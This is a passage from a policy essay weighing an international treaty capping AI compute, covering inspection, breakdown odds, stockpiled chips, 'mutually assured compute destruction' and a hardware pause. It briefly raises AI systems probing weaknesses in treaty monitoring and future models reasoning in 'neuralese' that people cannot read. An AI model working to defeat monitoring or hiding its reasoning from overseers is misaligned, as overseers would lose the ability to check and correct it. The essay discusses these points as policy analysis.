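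A treaty could reduce the hidden share of compute by allowing more searches, but the extra searches would cover the places governments least want a rival to see. Negotiators may have to accept some risk of a covert project, as the superpowers did with missiles, and let each side keep enough lawful computing capacity ready to respond to one.

### Can governments cap an industrial technology?

Many sceptics think the comparison with weapons is mistaken. A warhead has one purpose, and a government can count its warheads and agree to a limit. Most of a modern economy depends on computing power, and countries want more of it for reasons unrelated to their rivals. Lamberth and Scharre write that a ban on all AI would be like 19th-century states declaring "No industrialization". They also point out that there is no agreement on what counts as AI, which makes it hard to say what a ban would cover.

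This is a strong argument against banning AI in general. It is weaker against a cap on advanced chips in large data centres, because a treaty can define the cap by chip performance and quantity. Governments already use such definitions for export controls, and they already monitor uranium enrichment, an industrial process with peaceful uses. But chips have far more uses than enriched uranium, so capping them would cost the economy more than limiting enrichment does. Governments would also need to revise the definition regularly as chips and algorithms improved.

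The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, doubts more generally that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals, or abide by limits they have signed. It adds that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process. If that happened under a compute treaty, better inspectors would achieve little. In the first row of the earlier table, if A responded to only half of the breaches it found, its inspectors would have to find 67% of breakouts instead of 33%.

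Supporters of a limit reply that the main obstacle is a lack of political will. Engineers could probably develop adequate tools if Washington and Beijing asked for them, but neither government has. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that in nuclear talks, both sides must be open to a deal before anyone can seriously consider enforcement, and that today they do not seem to be. Coe and Vaynman instead think arms control is politically difficult because each side refuses the inspection that would satisfy the other's hawks.

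Both can be right, because how much inspection a government will accept depends on how much it fears a race. Suppose perfect inspection would raise a rival's payoff from conflict by 0.10. That increase could rule out a deal with a surplus of 0.08, but a deal with a surplus of 0.60 could easily absorb it. Better tools would reduce how much inspection exposes, and stronger evidence of danger would increase what governments were willing to risk. At present the tools are unfinished and, judging by their public statements, neither government is very worried, so rivals would probably accept chip counts long before inspectors in their laboratories.

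Political will can also change faster than engineers can build. Vaynman's 2026 book argues, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. If a frightening accident or a new president created an opening, negotiators might have only months to use it, so they could not wait two years for the monitoring equipment.

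## What could end the agreement, and what should happen to the compute then?

An agreement that passes every inspection could still end if it loses political support, which can happen quickly. A new government might dislike it, companies might lobby against it, or a country outside it might start to catch up. A dispute unrelated to AI could also end it. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander points out that the START treaties held for decades before tensions over Ukraine led to a suspension in 2023.

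If chips pile up while the agreement is in force, the race after it ends could be far more dangerous than the one it prevented. Negotiators therefore have to decide at the start what will happen to the compute if the agreement ends.

### A new government

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to limit its uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump still withdrew the United States in May 2018, less than two and a half years after the terms took effect. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the agreement ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad.

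Better inspection would not have answered those objections, because they were about the agreement's terms. The agreement also had weak political support in Washington. President Obama had never submitted it to the Senate as a treaty, most Republicans in Congress opposed it, and Trump had campaigned against it. Ratification would have helped only a little. The Senate had approved the 1972 treaty on missile defences, but President George W. Bush left it in 2002 after giving six months' notice.

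After the United States left the agreement, Iran became able to make material for a bomb faster than it could before the agreement. Iran had put about two thirds of its centrifuges into storage under international monitoring, but it kept its engineers and went on developing better machines. It stayed within the limits for about a year after the American exit, then began to exceed them. Before the agreement, Iran would have needed two or three months to make enough material for a bomb. The agreement lengthened that to about a year, but by early 2023 a senior Pentagon official put it at about 12 days.

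A change of government can have the same effect on a compute limit even if nothing changes in the race itself. Suppose A receives 0.70 of the benefits, the middle of the range in the base example. If a new government kept the old estimate of A's race share, 0.75, but thought the risk of catastrophe was only 2%, it would value a race at about 0.69 and narrowly prefer to stay. If it also thought A's race share was 0.80, it would value a race at 0.73 and leave.

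China has no contested elections, but its leaders and their views also change. A split well inside the range gives both countries some protection against a successor who is more confident or less afraid.

### Companies and local officials

A cap on compute costs data centre owners income every year, so they always have a reason to lobby against it. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson's essay for the research organisation Forethought, cites Nvidia's successful campaign against American export controls on its chips. That success was partial, because the United States relaxed the controls on the older H200 chip but kept them on the most advanced chips. But a treaty would affect far more of the industry than export controls do.

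Plan A would weaken one motive for lobbying by requiring companies to publish their methods. A company that persuaded its government to permit a new technique would soon have to share the gain with its competitors. The same rule would give companies less reason to pay for safety research, which competitors could also copy, so Plan A suggests large public subsidies for that research.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now thinks the United States should adopt domestic rules first. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he suggests requiring frontier companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and training. They currently use perhaps half for research and training, and he guesses the rule would slow progress by 25% or 50%. Many Americans already want AI regulated whatever other countries do. A limit with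 such domestic support could outlast the treaty, or at least make leaving it less attractive.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect that American companies would more or less obey the rules because courts enforce them, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this to Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles. Their argument assumes that Beijing would intend to cheat. It is strongest against rules that rely on each country to police itself, since inspectors could count chips without help from Chinese courts.

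Local officials in China might also violate the agreement even if Beijing wants to comply. Between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories from a national clean-air plan by under-reporting emissions and disabling air monitors. This changed only when the central government sent inspectors who bypassed the local governments. Local officials gain from investment and prestige, so they could shield an AI laboratory or a data centre in the same way.

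A hidden cluster protected by a Chinese provincial government would look to American intelligence much like a secret national project. The agreement should therefore give each government a short, fixed period to shut down a violation it did not authorise before the other side may treat it as a breach. China already admits international inspectors to civil nuclear sites, so outside checks that do not depend on independent domestic regulators have some precedent.

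### Countries that stay outside

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett calls a treaty self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining, given how the remaining members would respond in either case. He found that such treaties tend to attract few members when countries have the most to gain from cooperating.

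Suppose there are ten similar countries. Each one that restrains its AI development loses 2.5 units of value and makes every country, including itself, safer by an amount worth 1 unit.

- With three members, each gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one leaves, the other two would each get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so they give up too and everyone gets nothing. No member wants to leave.
- An outsider gets 3 from the three members' restraint without paying anything. By joining, it would get 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, so it stays out.

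The treaty is stable with three members, but the ten countries together gain only 22.5. If all ten joined, they would gain 75, but each could then do better by leaving.

The United States and China resemble the three members in the example, since neither could expect the other to continue alone, and smaller countries resemble the outsiders. Members can give outsiders a reason to join by reserving some benefit for members. In the example, a benefit worth slightly more than 1.5 makes joining the better choice however many others have joined. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed outside. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

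Other countries can't do much with AI at first, which is why Alexander thinks Plan A could work without them. But a ten-year pause gives them time to make progress. Suppose a country outside the agreement has a fortieth of American compute and copies the published algorithms. If the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, that country would need a little over six years to do the research the United States could do in one.

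Control of the chip factories is the best defence, because an outsider cannot easily replace Nvidia or TSMC, but this control becomes less effective as technology improves. Alexander warns that once a university's computers can train a dangerous system, no agreement between countries that distrust each other can hold, because anyone could be hiding a few such computers. He thinks governments have a few decades at most before this becomes pressing.

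### A 7% chance every year

One of Plan A's authors estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years. If the risk is the same each year, it is about 7% a year. At that rate, an agreement has a 71% chance of lasting five years, a 25% chance of lasting twenty and about a 12% chance of lasting thirty. These odds are the AI Futures Project's main objection to a halt that might need decades.

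The 7% estimate is a judgment, but American elections alone could account for it. If each presidential election had a one in four chance of producing a president who would leave the agreement, the chance of an exit would be 44% after two elections and 58% after three. The danger would then be concentrated around inaugurations, so a negotiator could use 7% only as an average.

The agreement looks more likely to break down than to be defeated by a secret project. Another of the plan's authors puts the risk of such a defeat at about 20% over the same ten years, or 2% a year. If the two risks are independent, the agreement has only a 40% chance of avoiding both in that time.

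Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%. If his colleague's 50% estimate for a breakdown is right, fewer than a third of breakdowns could end in catastrophe, even if every catastrophe followed a breakdown. This is optimistic for people who think the present race will probably end in disaster. It makes sense only if many breakdowns are partial, or if the agreement leaves the world safer than it was before. Whether it does depends largely on what happens to the chips.

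### Chips that pile up during a pause

Plan A pauses much software progress from about 2030 but lets compute grow. Davidson compares the growing stock to dry tinder because, if the agreement collapses, companies could use all the chips at once for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI systems.

His calculation starts from the AI Futures Project's own growth figures:

1. From 2030 to 2033, compute grows by a factor of 10⁰·⁷, or about five, each year. Three years of this multiplies it by about 126, which Davidson rounds to 100.
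2. One more year at that rate and six years at about 10⁰·² multiply it by roughly another 80, which he also rounds to 100. By 2040 the total increase is about 10,000-fold.
3. The project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.
4. A hundredfold increase is two steps of ten, so by 2033 the explosion is 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast. By 2040 it is 5⁴ = 625 times as fast, or about 600.

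An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

The third step matters most, and nobody has observed an intelligence explosion to check it against. In Kokotajlo's own, milder illustration, a year's progress in 2029 might take about a month in 2033, a roughly twelvefold speedup. Some work also has to happen in sequence. If researchers must wait a week for an experiment's result, more chips will not shorten the wait. The table shows how long a one-year explosion would take under different assumptions.

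| Assumption | In 2033 | In 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute gives five times the speed | 15 days | 14 hours |
| Ten times the compute gives 3.2 times the speed (square root) | 37 days | 4 days |
| Ten times the compute gives twice the speed | 91 days | 23 days |
| Five times the speed, but a tenth of the year cannot be shortened | 50 days | 37 days |

The claim that a year might shrink to a day is therefore fragile. But even in the slowest case for 2040, governments would have only a few weeks to notice and respond, so the broader worry remains.

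Algorithms would also accumulate, so a government that broke the agreement could immediately use every published technique that the plan's consortium had banned. More companies and countries would acquire enough chips to start an intelligence explosion, so each would have more rivals to fear and more reason to go first.

How much harm the build-up of compute does depends on how dangerous the race already was. Davidson observes that if an intelligence explosion already had a 99% chance of killing everyone, speeding it up could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, and the risk was only 10%, the build-up could create the danger the agreement was meant to avoid.

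### Data centres within the rival's reach

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side would be able to destroy the data centres the other had built since the agreement began. Kokotajlo describes two ways to arrange this and recommends using both.

Under the first arrangement, American chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need messages from the United States. Under the second, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where Chinese troops could reach them, and China would build in Canada. If troops approached, the owner would destroy its chips to keep the other side from taking them. Disabling a data centre would therefore not require a missile strike near a city, as it might if the data centre were in northern Virginia.

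Plan A would put the data centres near the rival because, if they were farther away, one side might successfully defend its own, the two might fight over them, or both might decide that destroying them was too much trouble. Plan A would deliberately create new vulnerabilities, whereas the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on uses existing ones.

If the agreement broke down, each country would use the compute it had kept in cold storage, which would restore the old balance between countries. These reserves would be small enough that a new race would not move much faster than the old one.

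This works only if almost everything else is destroyed. Suppose world compute is 1 unit in 2030 and 10,000 units in 2040. If 1% of the 2040 stock survived, the two sides would still have 100 units, and an intelligence explosion would be about 25 times as fast as in 2030. To keep it below five times the 2030 speed, they could leave no more than about 0.1% of the 2040 stock.

Mongolia and Canada would also have to agree. Kokotajlo says other countries could take their place, and that many would want to, because hosting data centres would give them money, influence and perhaps part ownership. Hosting would also let them seize or destroy the chips, so every host is another country where a change of government could upset the agreement.

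### Could the other side act in time?

Davidson's first objection is that a government might not detect a violation quickly enough. If an intelligence explosion takes two weeks, detecting it several days late could leave too little time to respond. A well-prepared violator would tamper with the monitoring equipment, start in secret and keep copying its new models and algorithms to a safe place. When the other side destroyed the data centres, the violator would enter the next race with a large head start. It could also use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring, so Davidson proposes that all AI systems refuse such work.

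Kokotajlo replies that publishing research logs makes violations much faster to detect. If auditors come once a month, a company has four weeks between visits to break the rules, and a specialist can disguise dangerous training as safety research. Under Plan A, a public website would show the logs in real time, and rival companies would have a strong incentive to look for violations. Alexander adds that the data centres' connections would be so slow that copying a model out through them would take decades.

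This works well against an open violation but less well against a violator who can forge the logs. Slow connections protect models better than algorithms, because models are enormous files, while a researcher can memorize an algorithm.

Danger from AI is also harder to recognise than a missile launch. One critic of the plan, in the discussion under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, notes that radar can show whether a country has launched its missiles. But an intelligence explosion might be visible only to a panel of experts who often disagree, so a government could have complete logs and still not know whether to act.

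Davidson's second objection is that destruction might take too long. The violator could secretly disable the electronic switches, disrupt enemy forces and fly in troops to hold its data centres. He suggests keeping each country's forces away from its own sites, but this would not solve the problem of a third power. If Europe caught up, it might have to put some data centres within China's reach and others within America's. The United States could then no longer stop Europe without Chinese help, so China and Europe could together start an intelligence explosion that the United States could not stop.

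### Would anyone press the button?

Davidson's third objection, which worries him most, is that governments might refuse to carry out the threat to destroy a violator's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects retaliation if it attacks. Under this agreement, the same expectation would protect the violator. If the United States broke the agreement and China destroyed American data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return, so China might do nothing in order to keep its own.

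The two sides would have to destroy chip factories and robots as well as data centres, because a violator that still had the factories and robots could soon rebuild. Plan A keeps them in special economic zones that the rival can reach. Davidson thinks that by the mid-2030s the two sides would have to destroy most of the physical economy.

A simple calculation shows how risky a government would have to think a fast race is before it ordered the destruction. Suppose it values what its country already has at 1. If it does nothing, it faces the fast race. If it orders the destruction, it loses a share L of what it has and then faces a slower race with a 20% risk of catastrophe. Ignoring any gain from winning, it should order the destruction only if the risk of catastrophe in the fast race exceeds 1 − 0.8(1 − L).

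| Share of the economy lost (L) | Risk from a fast race that would justify acting |
|---|---|
| 10% | 28% |
| 30% | 44% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 90% | 92% |

The threat of destruction is therefore credible early on and becomes less so as the economy comes to depend on AI, because destruction would become too expensive. The danger of a fast race would grow over the same years, but nobody can say whether it would grow fast enough to keep the threat credible. A threat to restart the race, by contrast, fails when the race is too dangerous, as Gan's model shows.

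The threat of destruction is also more credible coming from the United States than from China. Destruction would restore the old balance of compute and so raise the American share, which gives Washington an extra reason to act if China cheats. China would lose ground in the race and damage its own economy, so the United States might reasonably doubt that China would carry out the threat.

Kokotajlo accepts that the losses from destruction would be huge and says that they should be. If they were small, governments might threaten destruction over a tariff. He wants the losses to be large enough that a government would accept them only to stop something worse, such as imminent conquest by a rival. He concedes that other countries might not act against an American project that looked probably safe. But he argues that in that case those countries would themselves consider the danger moderate,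 and the world would have had several extra years to study it.

The argument depends on governments judging the danger correctly. Kokotajlo calls misjudgment by regulators his number one concern. An error would be more serious after years of growth in compute, because there would be much less time to notice and correct it.

Davidson suggests making the threat more credible by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb a violator's data centres without human approval. That would remove hesitation, but a false alarm could then trigger an attack. With a 1% chance of an error each year, the system would have an almost 10% chance of destroying both economies by mistake within a decade.

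### Steps short of destruction

Plan A has no formal procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In its scenario for 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI systems that keep learning while they work. American regulators think this is dangerous, but Chinese regulators disagree. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban on condition that the United States adopts one too. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* asks whether the plan is "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis" and contrasts it with the World Trade Organization, whose procedures are supposed to produce results that raw power would not.

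Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to impose, and invited critics to propose something better. He thinks transparency and the threat of destruction would improve on today's situation even without such rules, and that governments could use tariffs and other ordinary pressure in smaller disputes. But a government deciding whether to sign would want to know what would prevent a disagreement from ruining its economy.

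Washington would also worry about misuse. Suppose the American economy is worth 100 and depends on the exposed data centres and factories for 60% of its output, while China's is worth 80 and depends on them for 40%. After mutual destruction, the American economy would be worth 40 and the Chinese 48. China could then gain the lead by triggering a collapse for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Beijing might fear an erratic American president with the same power.

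The electronic switches could provide a middle step. If chips ran only while they received the messages, one side could shut down a suspect data centre for a week while experts examined it. Even if the suspicion proved false, the owner would lose only about 2% of that site's yearly output. The other side would probably retaliate in kind, but both could recover. Governments would be far more willing to use such a pause than to destroy factories, and an early response matters most when events move quickly.

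### The fallback shapes the deal from the first day

The more a side would have after a breakdown, the better it could do by leaving, and the more it can demand while the agreement lasts. In the base example, A's race share is 0.75. Suppose that A's share of the two sides' compute falls to 64% under the agreement, as the American share does under Plan A, and that race shares follow compute.

| What happens in a breakdown | A's race share | Risk of catastrophe | Least A will accept | Most B will concede |
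|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the reserves survive | 0.75 | 20% | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Everything survives | 0.64 | 20% | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Everything survives and makes a race more dangerous | 0.64 | 50% | 0.27 | 0.87 |

If only the reserves survive, A can accept a smaller share of compute without weakening its position in later talks, but if everything survives, B can use its new strength to demand more. As the last row shows, a more dangerous fallback gives both sides less reason to leave openly, so the agreement looks more stable by the participation test. But it also makes a secret breakout faster and more tempting, and makes the outcome worse if the agreement ends anyway.

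A will take all of this into account before it signs. In the earlier two-period example, A raced at once if it expected its race share to fall below about 0.69. If destroying the compute would restore A's race share to 0.75 and failing to destroy it would leave the share at 0.64, A would need to be at least 43% confident that the destruction will happen to sign instead of racing. If B kept what it had learned, as Davidson expects China would, and destruction restored A's race share only to 0.70, A would need to be about 79% confident.

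So the reserves have to be believable on the first day, even if nobody uses them for ten years. Negotiators should agree on their size and location before either side starts to build, and inspectors should check them throughout.

Under the same proposal, the reserves should also include things that would make a breakdown less damaging. Over time the two sides could add AI models with costly safety features, and large numbers of specialised chips that can run only those models. Hospitals and businesses could then keep some service after a breakdown, but nobody could use the chips to train a more powerful system. Carrying out the threat would do less economic damage, which would make the threat more credible. Inspectors would need to be sure that engineers could not convert the chips to run or train other models.

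### Pausing hardware instead

Davidson leans towards reversing Plan A's order. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, and let software improve slowly. If the agreement collapsed, the two sides would return to a race with roughly the chips they had at the start. Building more would take time, which everyone else could use to respond, and making the world safe again would not require destroying an economy.

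Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with this version, but he prefers his own for several reasons. Nobody can uninvent an algorithm, so each advance permanently raises what AI systems can do. He also suspects that new designs create more danger than larger versions of familiar ones. Finally, developers can use extra compute to make AI safer. Many AI systems now reason in written words that people can monitor, but future ones may reason in internal numbers, called neuralese, because that is more efficient. If readable reasoning needs ten times the compute, a world that keeps building chips can supply it within a year or two, while a world with a fixed stock would have to do a tenth as much with its chips.

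Better software also helps hidden projects. If algorithms improved threefold every two years, half the pace that Scher and colleagues cite, they would improve about 243-fold in a decade. A secret project with 0.5% of the world's current compute could then do more than all the world's chips can do now. Davidson would respond with tighter security, algorithms that work well only at very large scale, and software designed to run badly on any hardware except the lawful projects' own. None would be easy to combine with Plan A's policy of publishing research.

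His best argument is that pausing hardware first is the easier mistake to correct. Governments that start with a pause can build more chips later if they find that new software is too dangerous. Governments that start by building may discover that nobody can detect a violation quickly or is willing to destroy the data centres, and would then have to tear down some of the most valuable property in the world in peacetime. Since the threat of destruction becomes less credible as the stock grows, a hardware pause is the safer first step, at least until the two sides have tested their monitoring.

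A freeze would be harder for China to accept because it would hold the country at about a tenth of American compute, and China has refused to accept fixed inferiority in nuclear weapons. But China could catch up part of the way without adding much to the danger. If the world's stock is 100 units and China's part of it rises from 8 units to 20 while everyone else's stays the same, the total grows by only 12%. By the AI Futures Project's rule, an intelligence explosion would then be about 8% faster, compared with 25 times faster after three years of unrestricted building. The American lead would shrink from 10:1 to 4:1 and would stay at 4:1 after the agreement broke down, so Washington would want something in return.
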